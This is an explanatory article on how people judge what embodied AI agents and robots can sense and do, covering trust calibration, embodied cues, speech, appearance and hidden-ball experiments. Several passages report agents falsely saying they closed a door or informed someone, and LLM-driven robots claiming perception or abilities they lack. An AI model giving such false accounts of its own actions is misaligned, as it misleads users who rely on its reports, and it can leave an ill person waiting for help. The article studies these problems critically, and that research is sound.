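# How people judge what an embodied AI agent can sense and do in the physical world

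## Real-world ability, confidence and calibration

An embodied agent is an AI system with a body, either a physical robot or a virtual character on a screen, in a headset or in the user's own room. People judge what it can see, hear, move and change in its surroundings largely by how it looks, speaks, moves and pauses, because they often cannot see whether it did what they asked. These judgments have become more important as robots move into homes. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes, and lists Tesla, Figure and 1X among the companies now developing robots to work around people.

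A request in *Does a Digital Assistant Need a Body?* (Kim, Boelling and colleagues, 2018) shows what judging an agent's real-world abilities involves. Fifteen people, one at a time, sat in a small room wearing an augmented-reality headset, which adds virtual objects or characters to the user's view of the real surroundings. In one version of the session, they saw a virtual woman in the room, whom the experimenters introduced as a prototype lab assistant. The participant asked the agent to close the laboratory's main door, which was out of sight. The agent agreed, walked out through an open doorway, came back a while later and said, "I closed the main door." Nothing had happened to the door, because the agent's replies were recordings that controlled nothing, and a hidden operator triggered each phrase and movement. This is called a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person secretly runs an agent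 that participants take to be autonomous.

### Ability, confidence and reliance

The agent's *real-world ability*, meaning what it can actually sense or change in the physical world, did not extend to the door. Its *perceived ability* was whatever the participant in the chair believed it could do, and that belief may have ranged from certainty to complete disbelief. Thellman and Ziemke call part of this gap the "perceptual belief problem", a mismatch between a robot's perceptual and cognitive capacities and the capacities people think it has. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) takes up their term.

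Their term covers sensing and thinking, but closing a door also requires a means of acting on it. Kim and colleagues distinguished *awareness*, the agent's ability to sense, from *influence*, its ability to change something. Participants asked the agent whether anyone else was in the lab, whether it was quiet enough for an experiment and whether the room was warm enough, all of which concern awareness. Requests to close the door, pass on a message or switch off the recording equipment concern influence. Cameras, microphones and thermometers could give a virtual agent awareness, while networked devices and loudspeakers could give it influence. An agent may have one without the other. With a contact sensor on the door frame but no motor, it could detect that the door was open but couldn't close it. If it had a motor and no sensor, it could push the door without detecting that a chair was in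 the way. An agent needs both to close a door and truthfully report that it is closed.

*Confidence* is how sure a user is that the agent can do, or has done, one particular thing. These judgments differ because an agent that can open a door may still fail on a given attempt. Researchers usually measure confidence with a rating just after the task, often on a scale from 1 to 7.

Trust is broader than a belief about a particular fact or ability. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that researchers still use as a starting point, define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Some researchers measure trust before people use a system. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, showed online volunteers a short video about facial recognition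 for policing (711 people) or for payments (227 people) and used nine statements to score their general propensity to trust the system. Such a score can help a designer foresee problems, but it doesn't measure whether someone believes that a particular door is shut. Lee and See, drawing on studies of trust between people, found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific party.

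Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, doubt that "trust" is the right word for robots. They follow the philosopher Lars Hertzberg's account, in which a person who trusts someone lets them be the judge and so becomes open to betrayal. A robot can disappoint its user, but it has no interests that could lead it to betray anyone. That leaves only certain beliefs about the machine, which they call reliance and which is close to confidence as defined above.

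In most research on automation, and in what follows, *reliance* means what users do because of their confidence, such as delegating a job, obeying an instruction or not checking. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and note that time pressure, effort, workload and self-confidence all affect whether one leads to the other. A participant who doubts an agent's claim that the door is shut may stay put because getting up in a headset is a nuisance. Another may feel fairly sure and go to look anyway because something valuable is in the lab. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers nonetheless tend to measure well-placed trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow an AI system's predictions. Counting this way would misclassify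 the participant who stayed put as trusting the agent.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See, who had autopilots, ships and industrial plant in mind, described three properties of how well trust matches what a machine can do. Pagliarani and colleagues have since applied these properties to robots, and all three also apply to confidence in a single task.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Lee and See drew it as a diagonal line, where trust equals capability, on a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Above the line is *overtrust*, and below it is what they called distrust and later writers usually call *undertrust*. If a robot closes a door on 6 requests out of 10, a user who gives it a 60% chance is well calibrated and a user who gives it 95% overtrusts it. Judging whether a user's confidence is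 too high therefore requires measuring the robot's ability. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI systems that explain their outputs, much research still records trust as a single overall self-report. Such a report doesn't measure the system's capability, so it can't establish calibration by itself.

*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds at grasping 60% or 90% of the time. Good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration, or vice versa. If two robots have exactly those success rates, a user who gives each a 75% chance of success is right on average but has no resolution. A user who gives them 40% and 70% recognizes the full difference between them but undertrusts both by 20 points. General reassurance would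 help the second user but not the first, who needs some visible sign of which robot is more capable.

*Specificity* is how far trust attaches to the right function, mode or moment instead of to the whole machine. A user with poor functional specificity sees a robot grasp objects reliably and assumes that it will also hand them over safely. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, in which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. If a robot's cameras work badly after dusk, a user with good temporal specificity would trust it less in the evening and trust it again in the morning.

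These properties describe the user's judgement, but Pagliarani and colleagues argue that the robot's design must make accurate judgement possible. People cannot distinguish levels of ability that look alike from the outside.

All three also assume that somebody knows the true ability. Benk and Sokol object that this often fails. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool for the shorter path, gets a correct answer, and is injured on a route that has no shelter from a storm. The path's length can be checked, but it may have been impossible for anybody to know beforehand whether it was the right path to take. Calibration suits questions with checkable answers, such as whether a door is shut, and most requests to an embodied agent are of this kind. It would suit a task such as comforting a patient much less well. Even where the true ability can be measured, it can change. Pagliarani and colleagues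 describe a robot whose learned behaviour improves while its owner's view of it stays as it was after the first session, and hardware that wears out while confidence grows through uneventful use.

### The different harms of overtrust and undertrust

Lee and See give two accidents as examples of overtrust. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of undertrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

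The consequences of overestimating and underestimating an agent differ more when it has a physical body. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that overestimating a robot can lead to contact the person did not expect, while underestimating it leaves useful abilities unused. They want researchers to report the two errors separately because they have different consequences and remedies. Another request in the 2018 experiment illustrates the difference in consequences. Participants asked the agent to tell someone that they were not feeling well, and it falsely replied that it had informed someone. A participant who was really ill and believed the reply would have waited for help that nobody had been asked to give, whereas one who doubted a working agent would only have called for help as well.

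The asymmetry has exceptions. A bedridden user who never tries a working alarm because they don't believe it works may end up worse off than one who relies on it too much. Undertrust also tends to last, since people who expect little of a machine seldom try it and so never learn what it can do. Overtrust can last just as long when the task happens out of sight and nobody notices the failures.

The aim is for people's confidence in a machine to match its actual abilities. Beltrão and colleagues read the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) use "justified trust" to mean confidence in a machine whose actual abilities meet people's expectations and which gives them enough information to understand its behaviour.

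### When a cue is evidence

Users who cannot see the result have to work from *embodied cues*, the visible or audible features of an agent's body or behaviour from which people infer ability. The walk towards the door is one; a glance or a pause is another. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, fixes how far a cue ought to move a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the cue if the agent is able ÷ probability of the cue if it is not)

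Suppose a participant starts undecided about whether the agent can close the door, with a belief of 0.5. Kim and colleagues scripted the agent's walk towards the door, so it would have happened whether or not the agent had any means of closing it. The walk has a probability of 1 in either case, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the belief should stay at 0.5. A participant who thinks an able agent is three times as likely to walk to the door will triple the odds, which are the probability that the agent is able divided by the probability that it is not. The odds rise from 1 to 3, and the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A sceptic who starts at 0.2 and makes the same mistake ends at about 0.43, still doubtful but more than twice as confident as before.

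These mistakes compound. If the participant also counts the agent's look at the door and its spoken report as separate cues, each multiplying the odds by 3, the odds rise to 27 to 1 and the belief to 0.96. The correct belief is still 0.5, because one script produces all three cues.

A *diagnostic cue* is one that is more likely to appear when the agent has the ability than when it lacks it, so its likelihood ratio (the first probability divided by the second) is greater than 1. Suppose a participant would hear the latch click 80% of the time if the agent could close the door, and 5% of the time if it could not, because somebody else happened to close it. The click has a ratio of 16, which raises an undecided listener's belief that the agent can close the door from 0.5 to 0.94. Silence has a ratio of 0.2 to 0.95, which would instead lower that belief to about 0.17. *Direct feedback*, seeing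 for oneself whether the task was done, has an even larger ratio. Participants got it once, when the agent switched on a real floor lamp in front of them at the start of the session. This showed that the agent could switch on the lamp, but it is evidence about the door only to the extent that agents that can work lamps can usually work doors too. Treating it as proof that the agent can close the door would show poor specificity.

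Calling 0.75 an error may seem harsh, because the participant had no way of knowing that the walk was scripted. Whether it is an error depends on which agents the user might be dealing with. If every able agent walked to the door and only a third of the unable ones did, a likelihood ratio of 3 would be correct for a user who could not tell them apart. That user would be well calibrated across those agents but still wrong about this one. The ratio would fall as animation became cheaper. Once every unable agent also walks to the door, the walk is no evidence of ability, however natural it looks. A designer could make the walk informative again by playing it only after the door's motor had accepted the command.

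The calculation is a standard for good inference, but there is good evidence that people depart from it in a regular way. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people one card drawn from one of two decks, a green one with more spades or a purple one with more diamonds, and asked how likely each deck was. Almost everyone moved their estimate in the right direction, but few moved it by the right amount. People treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were, and made too little of strong ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked 500 basketball fans to judge a team's chances after each change in the score. They explain that people know which way a signal points but are unsure of its strength, so they settle on an intermediate estimate.

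Neither experiment involved an agent. If the pattern carries over to agents, users will read too much into a faintly informative gesture and perhaps too little into what they can plainly see. The pattern may not carry over neatly. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people start from a guess based on experience and correct it only as far as they attend to the details, and that when they neglect several details at once they can overreact to both weak and strong signals.

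### Why people read agents socially

Experience with other people would lead someone to guess generously about the door. A person who agrees to close it, leaves and comes back has nearly always closed it, because few people act out a task they cannot do. A ratio of 3 is modest for a human being, but it is a mistake to apply it to an animation.

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) defines anthropomorphism as the tendency to give nonhuman agents humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions. Their theory predicts that people do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and deal with the agent effectively, and when they lack social connection. A human-shaped agent that walks and talks would meet the first condition almost automatically. More recently, Mazzola and colleagues have argued that anthropomorphism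 leads people to overestimate robots, but that careful design can use it to make a robot's behaviour easier to follow.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their collaborators proposed that people respond socially to machines automatically, without believing that the machines are in any way human. They called this theory Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). In the founding experiment of 1994, a desktop computer tutored people and then praised its own performance. The 10 participants who rated the computer on the same machine gave it 5.6 on average, and the 10 who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, as though the first group were being polite to it. Heyselaar repeated the procedure in 2022 with 132 people, and both groups gave the computer 5.7 on average (*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, 2023). Heyselaar proposes that the effect occurs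 with new technology and wears off, though participants may also have assumed that the two machines shared their data and been polite on both.

Researchers disagree about what this means for newer machines. Participants in *One size fits all?* were less considerate towards robots than towards people, even after the researchers had adapted the task to robots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* starts from the expectation that the theory still holds for chatbots, which are recent and give richer social cues than a 1990s desktop computer. Politeness towards an agent is different from a belief about its abilities. A participant who feels no need to spare the agent's feelings and knows that it is software can still conclude that it closed the door, since software can operate doors.

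## What appearance and speech lead people to expect

People meeting an agent for the first time usually see its body before it does anything, and often hear it speak before it has finished a task. Few have enough experience of robots to correct that first impression. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), in *Perceived Robot Capability*, argue that people rely instead on popular culture and on comparison with something familiar, such as a human being. Either can lead people to form firm beliefs about an agent's physical ability from features that have little to do with that ability.

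### From form to function

People tend to assume that a robot has the functions that usually go with its form. A robot with hands seems able to pick things up, and one with a face seems able to listen. Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) named this habit *form-function attribution bias* in *FFAB*. *Warning*, a paper on misleading robot design, gives the example of people who assume that a humanoid robot can hold a conversation, and uses the term "expectation discrepancy" for the gap between what people expect and what the robot can do.

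A robot can fall short of people's expectations or exceed them. In *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, a study of college students who kept a robot kitten at home, every participant said the robot differed from what they had expected. Some had expected too much and were disappointed, while others had assumed they knew what a robot cat would be like and were pleasantly surprised.

A robot's form gives some evidence of its abilities. A robot with no hand or gripper can't lift a cup, so a missing part is a nearly certain sign of inability. Having a hand is much weaker evidence that the robot can lift the cup, because its motors may be too weak or nobody may have written the software. Kopecka and Such considered appearance when they chose robots for *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, because they wanted machines that people would believe capable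 of household chores. They left out making a bed because one robot might look unequipped for it. They accepted Nao, a humanoid less than 60 centimetres tall, because it seemed to have all the moving parts it needed for the chores, which included hanging up wet washing.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2024), in *Singing the Body Electric*, estimated how far people's expectations follow from a robot's looks alone. They used existing ratings of 165 robots. About 30 people had rated each robot from pictures. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each robot's average rating from 59 design features, such as its height and whether it had a mouth.

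The model predicted some expectations much better than others. Compared with guessing the same average rating for every robot, its squared error was 73% smaller for ratings of how well people could interact with the robot by touch, 60% smaller for nonverbal communication, and only 32% smaller for "perception and interpretation", the scale closest to awareness.

Perception ratings also varied less across robots. On a scale from −3 to 3, a typical robot's average rating was about 0.5 points from the overall mean for perception and about 1.2 points for touch. People who saw pictures of very different machines expected fairly similar sensing from all of them. This is understandable, since a missing microphone is harder to notice in a photograph than a missing arm. Dennler and his co-authors did not compare the ratings with what the robots could do, so the study cannot show which expectations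 were too high.

### Scanning and seeing

A robot's appearance also affects the words people expect it to use about itself. In November 2023, Kopecka and Such showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one robot, described as an autonomous household helper. A third saw Toyota's Human Support Robot, a machine with one arm and a gripper; a third saw Nao; and a third saw Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. A standard database rates their human likeness at about 10, 46 and 97 out of 100, respectively. Each participant read 10 actions that the robot had supposedly performed and wrote the explanation they expected it to give.

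The researchers sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied a mind. They counted "It saw creases in the fabric" as implying one because seeing is a human sense, but not an answer saying that it was dark and the robot's sensors had been triggered. The share implying a mind was 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation between which robot an answer was about and whether it implied a mind was weak, about 0.18 where 1 would be perfect.

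People who saw the Toyota robot were more likely than other participants to write that it had scanned something or used a sensor. Kopecka and Such treat scanning as measuring the surroundings, which is less than perceiving them. They suspect that participants chose mechanical terms to avoid treating the robot as a person, while accepting that it could register its surroundings.

The choice of word could affect people's confidence in what a robot can perceive. Someone who thinks a robot *saw* a creased shirt may assume it would also notice that the shirt was silk or that the iron was about to fall, while someone who thinks it *scanned* the shirt may expect only one measurement. The survey did not test this, and some of its other results suggest that looks had a limited effect on perceived ability. The share of answers that mentioned perception did not rise reliably with human likeness. When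 participants chose three words to describe their robot, 12 of the words for the Toyota robot meant "intelligent", compared with 5 for Nao and 9 for Nadine. Words meaning "autonomous" were about equally common for all three.

Participants gave answers that implied a mind nearly two times in three even for the Toyota robot. This may be because the instructions said that the robot worked autonomously and had already carried out the chores, which gave participants no reason to doubt that it could. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and used only one robot at each level of human likeness. Participants described Nadine, unlike the other two robots, as female and eerie, so human likeness was not the only difference between them.

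Participants were also less likely to explain a human-like robot's action by saying that the user had just asked for it. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may feel uneasy talking to such a robot, or may see it as a social being and hesitate to use it as a tool. If so, a human-like body could make people slower to give a robot orders even when they believe it can carry them out.

### Fiction and first descriptions

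Most people know robots better from films than from real life. Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, surveyed 433 people online, and only 46 had met a social robot (one built to interact with people). On average, respondents remembered 9 of 25 robot characters from 16 films and series, including *Terminator* and *Wall-E*. Horstmann and Krämer had earlier interviewed 13 students, 9 of whom brought up robot films.

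Horstmann and Krämer measured people's experience with robots by combining their contact with real robots, viewing of reports about robots, and knowledge of fictional ones. Knowledge of fictional robots contributed most to the measure and real contact least. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure expected robots to have more skills, by about a third of a standard deviation. Those who expected more skills also expected robots to play a larger part in their lives.

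On a scale from 1 to 5, these people rated robots' human-like skills at 1.56 on average and their machine-like skills at 3.56, so films had not persuaded them that real robots resemble film robots. The survey can't establish that fiction raised expectations, because people who already think highly of robots may choose to watch more films about them. The researchers controlled for a general liking of technology, which was associated with both watching these films and thinking highly of robots, but other differences could remain.

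People who knew more villainous robots were more afraid that robots would become superior to humans, according to *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*, an experiment that followed up the survey. This fear differs from undertrust, because someone who expects robots to take over thinks they are very capable. The survey predates ChatGPT, and respondents today could draw on their own conversations with AI systems as well as on films.

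What people are told about a robot can also change what they expect of it. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, set either high or low expectations for 24 people before they met one of two robot pets, the dinosaur Pleo or the dog AIBO. The descriptions changed what people initially believed the robot could do.

People with low expectations of the robot felt less disappointed and judged it more competent than people with high expectations did. Two theories had predicted the opposite. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who expect a good robot behave in ways that help it perform well. The other is confirmation bias, in which they notice its successes and overlook its failures.

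A more favourable judgement isn't necessarily more accurate. The low-expectation group may have judged the robot against what they had expected, in which case a modest performance would look good to them and poor to the others. The result is also fragile because the 24 participants were spread over four combinations of robot and description.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that lowering people's expectations of a robot helps them cope with its mistakes. UC Santa Cruz's article *robotic etiquette* reports an experiment by Laurel Riek of UC San Diego in which people hung a large banner with a mobile robot. Riek had secretly programmed the robot to make mistakes, such as dropping its end. People who had heard that it might malfunction recovered from the errors more quickly. But low expectations may also lead people to conclude that a robot is useless, as Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (2023)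 point out in *MUFaSAA Dataset*.

Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues have since tested expectation setting with 600 people online (*Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, 2025). They used videos of about two minutes, set in a restaurant where Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, took orders and Furhat, a stationary head with a projected face, asked customers about their meals. In the positive versions everything went smoothly. In the negative ones the robot misunderstood people, shut down partway through and broke social rules, for example by passing between two people who were talking. A check with a first group of 208 people confirmed that the videos changed what viewers thought of the robots.

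The remaining participants watched one of these videos and then saw the robot fail at a new task. Half of them also heard it explain the failure. The explanation improved opinions of Furhat, especially among people with low expectations, but made little difference for Pepper. Low expectations therefore helped under narrower conditions than the 2010 experiment might suggest.

The two experiments also set expectations in different ways. The mistakes shown in the videos were evidence about the robots, which a spoken or written description is not. The quality of that evidence depends on who chose the footage. A manufacturer that films twenty attempts and publishes only the best one tells viewers almost nothing about how often the robot succeeds.

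### Speech as a sign of physical skill

Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people treat a robot's speech as a sign of manual skill, even though adding speech doesn't make a robot better with its hands. They filmed a robot that entered a kitchen where an actor was washing dishes, opened a microwave, took out a ready meal and left.

The scene had eight versions. In four of them the robot succeeded, and in the other four it dropped the meal on the floor and left without acknowledging the mistake. For each outcome, the robot kept silent in one version, gave warnings in another, made small talk in a third, and both gave warnings and made small talk in the fourth. A typical warning was "Be careful, I'm going to move backwards." For small talk, it asked the actor whether he had watched game 6 of the NBA finals.

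The researchers recruited 225 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. They excluded those who failed questions about the videos or had taken part in an earlier study with the robot, leaving 186 participants. Each person watched two of the eight videos, chose the more capable robot, and rated both from 1 to 7 on social ability and on physical ability, which was measured by a list of household chores.

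Seeing the robot succeed made the largest difference to the physical ratings, which averaged 5.30 after success and 4.04 after failure. Speech raised them a bit less than a third as much, from 4.35 for silent robots to 4.74 for talking ones, although the talking robots handled the meal no better. When viewers had to pick the physically more capable robot, they chose a talking one in 60% of cases. In a companion experiment, doubling the robot's speed barely changed the ratings.

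The kind of speech seemed to matter as well:

| Average rating of physical ability (1 to 7) | Robot fetched the meal | Robot dropped the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 5.18 | 4.14 |
| Small talk | 5.59 | 3.93 |

Cha and colleagues suggest two reasons why small talk did better after a success. Small talk resembles everyday human conversation, which may lead people to credit the robot with more intelligence. Warnings may also have revealed the robot's limits, as participants commented that they "made it apparent what the robot could and could not do".

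But after a failure, some participants found it odd that a robot able to chat about basketball could neither acknowledge its mistake nor recover from it. Participants who had heard warnings were less surprised by the dropped meal, even when the robot had also made small talk. The researchers conclude that warnings set more realistic expectations, though several participants found the warnings tiresome.

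This interpretation is plausible, but the ratings support only part of it. Warnings raised the physical ratings compared with silence, though by less than small talk did. The effect of either kind of speech did not depend significantly on whether the robot succeeded, so the reversal after failure, a difference of 0.21 points, could be chance. The claim that warnings reveal limits rests mainly on the participants' comments. It is also unclear why a warning about moving backwards should affect what people think of the robot's grip. Perhaps people reason that a machine that asks others to be careful can't be relied on to avoid them.

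Even the lower ratings were probably too high. The study used videos partly because the robot could not perform the task dependably in front of visitors. Yet after seeing one successful attempt on film, viewers gave it an average of 5.30 out of 7 for chores ranging from laundry to child care. They not only overrated the robot but also generalized too broadly from one task, since fetching a meal is very weak evidence that a robot can look after a child.

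*Effects of Speech On Perceived Capability* (Cha, Dragan and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and smaller report, also found that small talk raised physical ratings, from 4.62 to 5.20 among 48 people. The result may not be independent, because those 48 people may have been among the 225 in the 2015 paper. Both papers give the same average age and the same average familiarity with robots, to the second decimal place, and the 2014 videos match four of the eight used in 2015.

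The 2015 statistics imply more ratings than 186 people could have given by watching two videos each, so the exact significance levels are uncertain. The finding that speech makes a robot look more dexterous comes from one research group, one robot and perhaps one set of participants.

### Fluent robots since 2024

In 2015 a robot needed a script to chat about basketball, but a cheap robot can now talk about almost anything by using a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to generate more of it. *Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3D-printed robot that converses through OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It has four motors for its legs and feet, two for its arms and one for its neck, but none that let it grip anything.

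If only well-funded laboratories could build a robot that held a conversation, a listener had some reason to think the rest of the machine was good too. Inexpensive robots that speak fluently remove that reason, so fluent speech is now weaker evidence of physical skill. Inexpensive animation would likewise make a robot's walk to the door weaker evidence of its other skills.

It is less clear whether people have adjusted their expectations. *What Am I?* (Ali, Green and Iqbal, 2024) varied fluency and competence separately in a face-to-face experiment with 60 people, mostly students. A Nao robot described an animal, and the participant guessed which one it was from a list. The fluent robot spoke grammatical English, while the other made mistakes such as "What I am?" The competent robot confirmed correct guesses, while the incompetent one rejected them and named the wrong animal. About 15 people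 met each of the four combinations and rated the robot from 1 to 5 after three rounds.

| Version of the robot | Verbal competence | Intelligence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, right answers | 4.53 | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Fluent, wrong answers | 4.60 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| Ungrammatical, right answers | 2.67 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| Ungrammatical, wrong answers | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.73 |

Fluency hardly affected how reliable people thought the robot was when it was right, but it raised their ratings by about a point and a half when it was wrong. People rated a robot that spoke good English and misjudged every round almost as reliable as one that spoke bad English and got every round right, and the difference was not significant. This is worrying for calibration, because fluency kept people's confidence up when the robot's performance should have lowered it.

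In Cha and colleagues' experiment, small talk helped after success and, if anything, hurt after failure. The two sets of results may differ because small talk is an extra ability that can make clumsiness look strange, while bad grammar is a fault that people may have taken, together with wrong answers, as a sign of a generally broken robot. The failures differed too, since Nao made errors of knowledge, not physical mistakes such as dropping something. Fluency did not improve every judgement of Nao. When the robot was wrong, speaking fluently made people no more likely to find that it had met their expectations or been a good teammate.

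Ali and her colleagues used recorded phrases, as Cha's team had, but robots that use language models have produced more mixed results. Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 people compare a social robot with text and voice agents on tasks such as choosing and negotiating. The robot led people to expect sophisticated non-verbal behaviour, so they seem to have wanted its body language to be as good as its conversation. It was good at building a connection but weaker at logical communication, and it could make people anxious.

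Giving a fluent model a body can also lower people's opinion of it. Abu-raddaha and colleagues asked six people to solve a crossword with help from both Botson and a voice-only version of ChatGPT, which used the same model. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the voice-only agent 4.33 for helpfulness and the robot 2.83, though they trusted the two equally to give correct answers. They said the conversation with ChatGPT flowed better, partly because its voice sounded more natural. Botson also required them to press a button to talk. Six participants are too few to settle the question, but the result conflicts with the idea that a body automatically makes people more confident in an agent.

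*Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) reports a similar drop for a system that talked people through a repair. In the physical version, people had to handle wires, remember spoken instructions and check whether a lamp was lit. Ratings of trust and competence averaged 4.87, against 5.74 in an earlier online version that used the same software. Perceived helpfulness stayed about the same. The ratings come from two separate studies, so the participants may have differed, and the physical task was harder. The lamp's direct feedback may also have left less room for a good impression based on conversation alone.

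None of these four experiments measured whether people thought the robot could do physical chores, so they can't show whether the 2015 effect has grown or faded. People who have used chatbots know that software can talk well without having hands, which should make them less likely to infer physical ability from speech. But a robot that answers any question about laundry may seem to know how to do the washing. Ali and colleagues' results at least suggest that fluent speech still makes people think better of a robot in general.

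### Claims to abilities the robot lacks

A second problem with fluent robots is that what they say can be false. Researchers scripted the false report in the 2018 door experiment, but a language model can generate one without anyone planning it. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, trace the risk to these models being disconnected from the robot's hardware and surroundings. Unless a designer supplies it, the model has no information about whether the arm works or the camera is on. The robot can therefore imply knowledge, perception or abilities that it does not have.

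Designers usually supply such information in a prompt, the written instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. Ashok and colleagues examined the prompts in 10 recent studies of robots that use language models, including Pepper, Nao and Furhat. Nine gave the robot an identity and six specified its task. None stated the limits of its body, sensors or other abilities, and none had the robot tell users that it ran on a language model.

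Botson's prompt, which its designers published in full, shows how this happens. It describes the model as the "brains of a helpful assistant embodied into a robot" and includes a warning that speech recognition may introduce errors. It doesn't mention that the robot can't grip things or that its camera is not yet connected to the model. If a user held up the crossword and asked whether Botson could see it, the model would have no basis in the prompt for answering no.

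An incomplete prompt can lead a robot to make false claims, but it doesn't show how often robots do so. Ashok and colleagues chose 10 representative studies, not a complete survey, and examined only instructions, not conversations. Their workshop discussions with 27 specialists in human-robot interaction raised concerns about hallucination and deception but produced no count of cases.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a category for messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its own abilities, including its ability to do physical tasks. A chatbot's claim to have done something physical is usually easy to disbelieve because it has no body, but the same claim is far more credible from a machine with arms.

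Some robots describe their abilities to users. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of robots with language models, reports that people prefer robots that volunteer what they can do. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) compares three ways for a robot to tell people its capabilities in a restaurant scenario, and concludes that telling them leads to more natural conversations.

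The review also describes agents that tell users when an action is complete. Such a message is evidence of completion only if the software produces it from a sensor reading, rather than the language model generating it as the natural next thing to say.

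## Judging what an agent can see and hear

A robot has to detect a cup before it can pass it to anyone. Someone who asks for the cup is therefore assuming that the robot can see it, and the robot's body may do little to show whether that is true. Thellman and Ziemke call this the perceptual belief problem. A perceptual belief is what someone takes to be true of their surroundings because of what they have perceived, for instance that the cup is on the left. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (2021), they argue that people can make sense of a robot's behaviour only if they can tell what it has perceived, and that most people do not understand robots' sensors well enough to do so.

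People can usually judge what another person sees without effort. Someone in a corridor can predict whether a stranger will step aside by checking whether the stranger has seen them. Human eyes work in much the same way, so they only need to know where the stranger is looking and whether anything blocks the view. The same reasoning can fail with a robot, which might use a laser that detects people in complete darkness, or a camera that covers only a narrow strip ahead. A person who correctly assumes that the robot avoids obstacles will still predict its path wrongly if they are mistaken about whether it has detected them.

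### The hidden-ball experiments

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See What I see?*, ran four experiments to test what people assume a robot can perceive. The 155 participants, mostly in their twenties, watched videos of the robot Pepper behind two baskets. Someone put a ball in one basket and asked Pepper where it was, and Pepper answered by pointing. Then a curtain closed in front of Pepper, someone silently moved the ball to the other basket, and Pepper was asked again.

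An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at the robot's left or right arm before it moved. People tend to look where they expect something to happen, so a glance at the arm on the old basket's side suggests the participant did not expect the robot to have seen the move. Psychologists have used this method with two-year-olds because it doesn't require them to put a belief into words. It works less well with adults watching robots. In a typical test, only 38% of participants made a usable glance, so the results rest on far fewer observations than the figure of 155 suggests.

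| What hid the move from the robot | Participants | Usable glances | Towards the old basket | Towards the new basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque curtain | 30 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Transparent curtain | 30 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Opaque curtain, noisy containers | 30 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

When the curtain was opaque, 11 of 13 glances fitted the assumption that it blocked the robot's sight as it would a person's, a split unlikely to arise by chance (p = .022). Thellman and Ziemke point out that this assumption would mislead people about a robot that could see through fabric. It would be correct for a robot with an ordinary camera. The experiment therefore shows what people first assume but can't show that they are wrong, especially since the Pepper robot in the videos had no working vision.

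With the transparent curtain, only 6 of 10 glances went to the new basket, which is no better than chance. Nearly all of them should have gone there if people assumed that robots see as well as humans do. Participants may have doubted that a machine could see through a plastic shower curtain, or they may have had no firm view. Ten glances are too few to tell, and the researchers calculate that they would have needed at least 30 to detect a medium-sized preference for one basket.

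In the hearing test, the containers made distinctive sounds when someone opened them or dropped the ball in, so a person behind the curtain could have worked out where the ball had gone. All eight glances reportedly went towards the old container. By the researchers' own coding, this means participants thought the robot could not use the sounds. Yet Thellman and Ziemke report it as evidence that participants thought the robot could, and later cite it as a sign of how strongly people assume human-like senses. Either the reported direction or the conclusion must be wrong.

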